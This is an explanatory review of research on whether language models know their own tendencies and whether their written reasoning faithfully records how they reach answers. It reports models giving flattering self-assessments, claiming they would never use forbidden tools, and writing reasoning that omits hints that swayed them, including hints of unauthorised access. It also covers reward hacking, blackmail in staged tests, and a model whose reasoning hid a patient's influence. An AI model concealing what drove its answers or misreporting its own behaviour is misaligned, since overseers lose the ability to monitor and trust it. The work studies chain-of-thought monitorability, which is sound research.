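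Philosophers use the term privileged access for the knowledge people have of their own states, such as hunger, without observing their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model's accurate report only appeared to show privileged access. In Comşa and Shanahan's example, a model correctly inferred its own temperature setting, but it did so from the style of the text, which anyone could have read. When researchers asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

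### The dispute over self-prediction

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions about its own behavior with a second model's predictions about the same behavior. They gave the first model a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and recorded how it continued. In a separate conversation, they asked it for some property of the continuation, such as its second letter. If the model had continued with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". Because the question asked for a property, the model couldn't get it right just by continuing the prompt. The researchers also did not let it write out its reasoning before answering.

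Before fine-tuning (further training), models did little better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen during fine-tuning.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
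|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model had the advantage on its own behaviour, so the result can't be due to one model being a better predictor in general. Extra data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The altered model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it on questions about the new behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally simulates its reply and then works out the requested property of that reply.

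The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Even after training, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the length of their reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers, which is closer to what users care about. Its predictions were 74.5% accurate, while GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate.

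Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no sign that models without special training have privileged access to their own knowledge of grammar. They chose grammar because a language model assigns a probability to any string of words, which gives a direct measure of its preferences. They compared the probabilities a model gave to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, then asked the model which was better. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match another model's.

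A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it would have some advantage in describing itself even without privileged access. To control for this, Song and colleagues included very similar models among the 21 open models they tested, some differing only in the random numbers that started their training. A model's verbal answers matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well as its own. After adjusting for how similar each pair of models was, the researchers found no extra agreement when a model was compared with itself. They got the same result with word prediction, including on nonsense sentences that have no right answer.

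Song and colleagues point out that Binder's experiment had no such control. Llama may have predicted itself better than GPT-4o did because GPT-4o is a very different network, and a model very similar to Llama might have predicted it equally well. But Song's null result covers only grammar and word choice, and the paper accepts that larger closed models might behave differently. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because only Binder's trained models to predict themselves.

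Later studies have not settled the question. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models on four tasks without fine-tuning them. The tasks included predicting a given word of their own reply and writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model must guess a secret word. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the study did not include near-twins, and a copy may do well with a model's clues because it has the same word associations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction. Other work has found that a model's own explanations can predict its answers better than another model's explanations do.

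### Asking about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) ran a much larger comparison. It asked about general tendencies, which are closer to what people want to know about a model than the second letter of its reply. The study used nine evaluations, fifteen ways of predicting behaviour and twelve model configurations from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with reasoning off and with reasoning set to low.

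Each evaluation measures a rate under a range of conditions. In the capability evaluation, the conditions are the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and the rate is the model's accuracy on 20 questions in each subject. In the sycophancy evaluation, the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user disagrees. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions of these rates by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero.

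In the basic method, the model is given a description of a situation and estimates how often, out of 100 such cases, it would act in a certain way. Other methods give the model more information, such as its measured rates on other conditions or the exact questions used in the evaluation. In the main control, the model gets the same information but estimates the rate for "capable AI agents in general" instead of for itself. Another control predicts the model's behaviour from other models' answers about themselves. The simplest control predicts it from the average of the other models' measured behaviour, without using any model's answers.

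| What the prediction uses | Average over evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Description, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Description, asked about a generic agent | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's own record, read by the model | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| The model's own record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Exact questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Exact questions, asked about a generic agent | 0.28 | 0.40 |
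| Exact questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The two rows that use the model's record are averages over eight evaluations, because the ninth had no earlier conditions from which to draw a record. More information helped, but asking the model about itself rather than a generic agent did not. When the model was shown the exact questions, the difference between the two was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.03. Blandfort and Pawar also found that each model's answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the other models' behaviour.

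The results remain weak after accounting for measurement noise. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 80%, its score on 20 questions will typically be off by about 9 points, so even a forecaster who knew the true rates could not reach a correlation of 1. For each model on each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation the noise would allow, which they call the noise ceiling. They excluded cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71. In the remaining cases, models that saw the exact questions typically reached 27% of the ceiling when predicting their own scores.

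They also wrote down their thirteen main claims before scoring the final test data. Nine held as stated, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures further weakens the case for self-knowledge. In the development data, models had seemed to have some special insight into their own capability and into their behaviour on PropensityBench, which tests whether they use forbidden tools under pressure. That advantage disappeared in the test data.

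### Why the capability result is less informative

Most models find the same exam subjects hard, so there is little for a model to know about its own pattern of strengths that isn't also true of others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model. If r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling, the share is

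1 − (r/c)².

If r is 0.83 and the ceiling is 0.85, for example, the share is 1 − (0.83/0.85)² = 0.05. Their estimate for capability is about 0.04. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could therefore barely have beaten a good general theory of which subjects are hard, so a model's failure to beat that theory is weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge.

The other evaluations are a better test because models' behavior differs more on them. The table shows correlations when the predictor is given the exact questions.

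| Evaluation | Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about a generic agent | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing an answer it thinks is wrong to earn more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | Dropping a correct answer under pushback | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
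| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| DiscrimEval | Treating demographic groups differently | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| τ² transfer | Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| τ² policy | Breaking the airline's rules for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or lethal inaction in staged scenarios | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

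On DiscrimEval, about three quarters of the reliable variation is model-specific, yet models' predictions about themselves matched their behaviour no better than their predictions about a generic agent did. Self-predictions did better than generic ones on the two airline evaluations, where much of the variation is also model-specific. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but each of those correlations is based on only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of a long conversation. Combining self-predictions with other models' behaviour also predicted a model's behaviour slightly better than other models' behaviour alone, mainly on DiscrimEval and sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar caution that this extra information could still be general, since a model might interpret the questions in a way that the other models did not.

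To predict whether it will answer a question correctly, a model must predict its answer and judge whether that answer is true. A model could predict every answer it will give and still misjudge its score, because the false beliefs that lead to its wrong answers would also lead it to judge those answers true.

Going by the capability figures, someone choosing a new model can predict which subjects it will find hard much better from other models' scores than from its own description of its strengths. Those scores are less useful for judging how good it is overall, because correlation only measures whether the highs and lows fall in the same subjects.

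In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal states hold information about its own capability that another model's states lack. They trained activation probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal states, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They compared probes that read the model's own states with probes that read another model's states on the same question. On ordinary test sets, the two kinds did about equally well in most comparisons. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of the other's.

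The researchers then scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Reading the model's own states now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths. One explanation is that models have memorised different facts, whereas a hard calculation is hard for all of them. The experiment used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not ask them to say anything. It shows that a network contains some information about success that is specific to that model, but the model may not use it when it describes its abilities.

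### A more flattering answer about itself

Asking models about "you" instead of a generic agent did change the rates they gave. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On capability, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher with a description and 2 points higher with the questions. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so its findings are less certain than those from their planned comparisons.

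The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. On reward hacking, models asked from a description overestimated the generic agent's rate by 31 points and underestimated their own by only 2. On PropensityBench, by contrast, the models' answers about themselves were 42 points too low on average, because every model answered that it would never use the forbidden tool. On capability, models underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points and a generic agent's by 15. When they could see the exact questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points.

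More capable models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, correlations for self-reports were 0.02 higher for the three frontier models than for the smaller ones. The interval for that difference ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behavior when given the exact questions, but it also helped them predict a generic agent's behavior.

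### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether fine-tuning could give a model the self-knowledge it lacked. They repeated Binder's training with 30,000 examples in which a model predicts a property of its reply to a single prompt, then checked whether the model had become better at describing its general tendencies.

| Model | Accuracy on new single prompts, before and after | Correlation of self-report with behaviour, before and after |
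|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The training worked well on the skill it targeted and had little effect on the other. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that when a model replies to one prompt, the information that determines the reply is present in the network at that moment, so training can teach the model to report it. They suggest that a tendency across many situations comes from the whole network and may not be represented at any one moment. A claim such as "I'm good at contract law" describes such a tendency, so a model's success at predicting single replies is little reason to trust it. Experiments that inject a concept into a network's internal states and ask the model to report it also concern a momentary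 state.

In separate runs, the researchers measured how strongly each model leaned toward answering "yes" on different topics, then trained it to predict those rates. The models became much better at this, even on topics left out of the training. But the training also changed their leanings, substantially in Llama's case, so the model was partly describing an earlier version of itself. Fixing this would require measuring the new behaviour and training again, which could change the behaviour once more.

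Some improvement carried over to DiscrimEval, but part of it came from the models behaving more like one another after training, which makes any general description more accurate. After Blandfort and Pawar subtracted that effect, gains of 0.07 to 0.29 remained for the four models. They found no consistent gain on capability or sycophancy.

### Predicting refusals, word associations and difficulty

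*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked 15 models, without fine-tuning them, to predict their own replies in three situations. In one test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word and, in a separate session, predicted which of several words were on its list. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. The paper gives chance as 50%, but a model that always answered "no" would also have beaten that, because most of the offered words were not on the lists. The models usually erred by claiming words they had not listed.

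Another test used about 1,000 requests, some harmless and some that models are supposed to refuse. Each model predicted whether it would answer a request, received the request in a new session, and then judged whether its reply had answered it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions agreed with its later judgement only 32% of the time. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering. A developer who relied on such predictions would think the model more cautious than it is. Some of the errors may have come from the last step, because each model judged its own reply.

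In the third test, models sorted groups of four exam questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. Difficulty depended first on whether the model got the question right and then on how many tokens it used. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%. Reasoning models ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly and their non-reasoning counterparts 68.7%, although the reasoning models answered more questions correctly. Even the higher scores may not come from self-knowledge, because Ezra and colleagues did not check whether one model's ordering would fit another model equally well.

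### Do differences in self-description match differences in behaviour?

A study can also rule out general knowledge by comparing many models and testing whether those that claim more of a trait, such as caution, also show more of it. If every model gave the same description of a typical assistant, their descriptions wouldn't correlate with how cautious each one is.

Contreras (2026) used this design in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier studies had given models human personality tests, so a mismatch with behaviour might only have meant that human traits describe models poorly. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits and were very consistent. Contreras then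 collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits.

| Trait | Correlation between self-report and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |
| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 |

The average was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Verbosity was a partial exception, but with only 25 models its interval still includes zero, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply. The result for guardedness is more informative because people rated that trait most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters placed it well above average. The models' answers were stable and differed from one another, but those differences did not match the ones people saw in their behaviour.

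Using another language model as the judge could have hidden part of the problem. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from a panel of three language models, but at 0.18 with human ratings. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive because it comes from a single uncorrected test. Still, it gives evaluators a reason to check self-descriptions against human ratings or measured outcomes, and not just against ratings from a similar model.

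### Competence that a model does not state

In Song's study, models were accurate both in the probabilities they assigned and in their verbal answers, but the two often disagreed about individual sentences. A model can therefore assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence and still pick the wrong one when asked.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, measured this mismatch in 101 languages. The two sentences in each test pair differ by one inflection, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains". They measured a post-trained model's accuracy first by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, and then by asking it which sentence is correct. The inarticulate gap is the first accuracy minus the second. A positive gap means the model has grammatical knowledge that its answers don't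 reflect.

| Largest model tested in each family | Accuracy from probabilities | Accuracy when asked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

The gap shrinks as models get larger, at least in languages with plenty of training text. In the seven best-resourced languages, it fell from 23 points in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 4 in the largest. In the languages with the least text, it stayed small only because the models had learned little of the grammar. Languages with a large gap before post-training usually had a large one afterwards, so the difficulty seems to start in pretraining.

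To answer a question about grammar, a model must know the grammar, understand the instruction and reply with the right option number. The gap may therefore reflect trouble with the question as well as poor access to knowledge. The probabilities are also an imperfect measure of what a model knows. Post-training lowered Gemma 4's accuracy from probabilities by more than 9 points but its accuracy when asked by only 2, so its gap became negative. In languages with little training text, models often did better from probabilities after the researchers added a line in that language identifying the sentence's language, so the original measure had missed some of their competence.

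## Experiments that alter the prompt or the written reasoning

To find out what caused a model's answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. They can add a hint to the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it, or edit the chain of thought and let the model continue from the altered text. Most of these experiments use exam questions or puzzles rather than questions about the model's own abilities, but they provide much of the evidence on whether written reasoning reliably records how a model reached its answer.

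### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The evaluator asks the same question in a new conversation, after adding the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model now answers C, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. The evaluator then checks whether the chain of thought gives the professor's opinion as a reason for choosing C, and counts it as unfaithful if it contains only arguments from the subject matter. The evaluator excludes questions on which the model still answers B.

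Models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so some switches to C would have happened without the hint. Evaluators need to run the original question repeatedly to estimate how many. They also have to decide what counts as mentioning the hint. For example, a chain of thought might bring up the professor only at the end, as agreeing with a conclusion already reached. Evaluators usually leave this decision to another language model, which sometimes makes mistakes.

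Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased the prompts by, for example, arranging the worked examples so that the answers followed a positional pattern, or attributing an answer to an authority. This shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but their explanations did not mention the biases.

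In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two models that write long chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, with the answer included and the model left to decide whether to use it. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

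The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models also seemed to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

Chen and colleagues then trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and therefore to report more of what influenced it. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, they rewarded models solely for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to, which gave the models no reason to mention the hints. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, and in most of the test scenarios their reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. For example, a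 model asked which of four things increases cancer risk might see a hint pointing to fish and write a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

These situations were contrived, as the researchers acknowledge, and the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", in separate conversations. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. One contradiction could be a slip, but if a model leans towards "yes" across many pairs and its stated facts change to fit, the reasons it gives probably did not produce the answers. The drawback of this design is that nobody knows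 what did produce them, whereas in a hint test the evaluator planted the cause.

### Results from open-weight models

Young repeated the hint test on twelve open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 exam questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. Model family and training method predicted the acknowledgment rate better than size did.

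Even the lowest of these rates is slightly above the 2025 figure for R1, but the two studies scored replies differently, so the increase doesn't show that models have become more faithful. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 replies, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that gave someone's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness percentage therefore depends heavily on which hints were used and how the replies were scored.

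Users often see only the final answer, which usually reveals less than the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched 10,506 replies in which these models had chosen the wrong option suggested by a hint, checking the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where words related to the hint appear | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
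| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning-only share differed widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers contained any of the words, although 93% of its chains of thought did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest score in the first study, which judged the full reasoning, but 92.5% of its replies here mentioned the hint in the reasoning and not in the answer, so someone who reads only its answer will almost never learn about the hint.

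The size of this effect is uncertain because Young searched for keywords such as "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long discussion of a science question for other reasons. Young also counted a reply as influenced whenever it matched the hinted wrong option, even if the model might have made that mistake anyway. Still, the gap between 55.4% and 0.5% is too large to come from errors in the keyword search alone.

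The kind of hint again made a difference. When a professor's opinion pointed to the wrong answer, 58.8% of replies mentioned it in both places. When the prompt indicated that the model had previously given that answer, 72.2% of replies mentioned this only in the reasoning.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

An agent gets much of its information from files, emails and search results rather than from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of information affects what the model mentions in its reasoning. In one scenario, the model advises on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from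 which the model must infer them. It appears with identical wording in either the user's message or the result of a tool call.

Their measure is stricter than a mention. The reasoning has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the share that follow it without stating so is

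F × (1 − V).

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those state the decision, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers follow the preference without stating the decision.

All fifteen open-weight models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when the prompt stated it. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Eleven of the models took a separate test in which they had to identify the preference from the material. All eleven scored above 80%, so trouble reading the cues doesn't explain the gap.

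Instructions helped only a little. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but in Qwen 3.5 it did so mostly by making the model less open about cues in the user's message. Some answers counted as following a preference may have matched it by coincidence, because Gema and colleagues checked only that the same model had not taken a firm position without the cue.

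### Can a hint work through the reasoning without being named?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network performs a huge number of operations, and any account in ordinary language has to leave most of them out. A hint might lead a model to consider different facts, which the model might then write down and reason from. The text would describe reasoning that really took place, but it would fail the hint test because it didn't mention the hint.

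To test this, they first ran the usual hint test on three small models. In every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the changed answers counted as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the model had been relying on the text even though it never mentioned the hint.

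They also separated the two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p be the probability the model gives to the hinted option. The direct effect comes from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it:

direct effect = p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning).

The indirect effect comes from removing the hint from the prompt and keeping the reasoning the model wrote when it had seen it:

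indirect effect = p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning).

Suppose the model normally gives the hinted option, C, a probability of 0.10. If that probability rises to 0.35 with the hint and the old reasoning, the direct effect is 0.25. If it rises to 0.45 with the new reasoning and no hint, the indirect effect is 0.35, and the written steps alone make the model more likely to choose C.

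With the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect on every question set, even though the reasoning did not name the hint. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when metadata gave the answer, but the indirect effect was usually larger with a subtler hint, in which black squares marked the suggested option. Two bigger models gave mixed results. In one, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written after the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

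This is good evidence that unnamed hints can act through the written steps, so the text sometimes affects the answer. But it doesn't show that the text is an accurate account, because a hint can also determine which steps the model writes, as the colleague's total of 75 did in the earlier example. Leaving out a hint that reversed the answer is still unfaithful under Barez and colleagues' completeness condition. The hint test is best read as measuring whether a reader would learn about one particular influence from the text. Editing the reasoning is a better test of whether the model used what it wrote.

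Zaman and Srivastava have another argument that is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured the chance that at least one of k samples named the hint. If c of n samples name it, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For the small model Gemma 3 with the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% at k = 16. They take this as a sign that most of the omissions reflect limited space. But the measure cannot fall as k grows. If a model named the hint in just 13% of its chains of thought on every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A user normally sees one chain of thought, and would find no mention in most cases. The judge that detected mentions was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones, although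 the results of the other tests held up when the researchers kept only chains of thought that shared no words with the hint.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could change a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The hint might lead to plainly bad logic that the same model would reject if it had not seen the hint, or it might slightly bias each sentence until the answer changes. It might also act only at the start, when the model frames the question, or only at the end, when it weighs the evidence. The paper proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to find where the answer shifts. A careful reader could catch bad logic without knowing about the hint, but a slight bias spread over fifty reasonable sentences would be much harder to spot.

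### Editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues developed the other design in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They left the question unchanged and edited the model's written reasoning in several ways, each of which tests something different.

| Edit | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The model did not need the later steps | It needed them |
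| Insert a mistake | The model ignored or repaired it | The model used the altered step |
| Rewrite the text in other words | The exact wording did not matter | The wording may have carried information that a reader would miss |
| Replace the text with dots | The model did not need the content | It needed it |

According to Young, Lanham and colleagues found that Claude models relied on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. Whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer therefore depends partly on the task.

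Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, investigated what determines whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On maths problems they might change a 2 to a 7, and on other questions they might insert a confident statement of the wrong answer. Their main results come from Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model.

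| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Altered steps that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more often the altered step determined the answer. The kinds of edit differed between the question sets, so Jia and Mu also tried each kind on easier and harder material. Inserted statements misled the model on 6.5% of the easy maths problems, while changed numbers misled it on 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems. The pattern also held across exam subjects, which share a format. Altered steps led to wrong answers 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts.

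A model that carries an error through to its answer has clearly used the text, but one that recovers may have either ignored the altered step or noticed the mistake and fixed it. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases with a language model as judge, but the share of recoveries it classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. Part of the trend may also arise because models are worse at spotting errors in material they find hard. A second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same trend. In a third, which had learned from a reasoning model, altered steps led to fewer errors and difficulty mattered less, possibly because such models check their work more.

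In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) avoided unnatural edits by restarting the model 50 times from each step of its own reasoning and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one competition geometry problem, a step that found a sign error raised the rate from about 52% to 94%. A similar-looking earlier step ("maybe I made an error in the problem setup") did not change it. They called a step consequential if it changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were rare, at about 2% in one small model, and responses to easy problems were less likely to contain any. Other language models were poor at identifying them by reading.

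They also combined this method with a hint test. The model judged who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes, with or without a cue pointing to the opposite of what most people thought. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time.

That may help to explain why hints on hard questions often go unmentioned even though reasoning tends to matter more on hard questions. Once the prompt supplies an answer, the question is no longer hard, because the model can copy the answer. But a lack of consequential steps doesn't prove that the model could do without the text. A model that always writes the same necessary calculation will reach the same result when restarted just before it. Du and colleagues therefore show that the cue largely settled the outcome in advance, but Zaman and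 Srivastava may still be right that hints can act through the text. Researchers can also read some models' answers with activation probes before the written reasoning ends, which again suggests that part of the text comes after the decision.

Each test covers only part of the question. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish results from hint tests, from edits that disrupt the reasoning and from paraphrasing, and compare scores before and after post-training. It found that no leading developer reports all of these.

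### Models that need less written reasoning

A task that one model can do only by writing out its reasoning may be easy enough for its successor to do without it. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) measured how much models can do without writing any reasoning, using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They express the result as a time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 it was just over three minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about once a year for six years, and their median projection was that it would exceed seven minutes by 2028.

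GPT-6 Astra appears to be well ahead of that trend, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute test on math competition problems, in which Astra's time horizon without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. The test also covers only mathematics, so the figure is not directly comparable with Gould and Ward's projection.

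OpenAI had a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done, including whether a planted change in the prompt had influenced it. The second model did worse with Astra's reasoning than with GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra's was shorter, less informative, and more often empty or nearly so. Much of the difference disappeared when Astra and Sol had both written at length. The difference remained on a set of health questions in which the prompt included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical rationale.

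On those health questions, however, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The open-weight models in Young's study mostly put such acknowledgements in the reasoning and left them out of the answer, so an evaluator who reads only the reasoning or only the answer may draw the wrong conclusion. OpenAI also found that Astra can shape its written reasoning more deliberately than its predecessors could.

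### Planting a cue about ability

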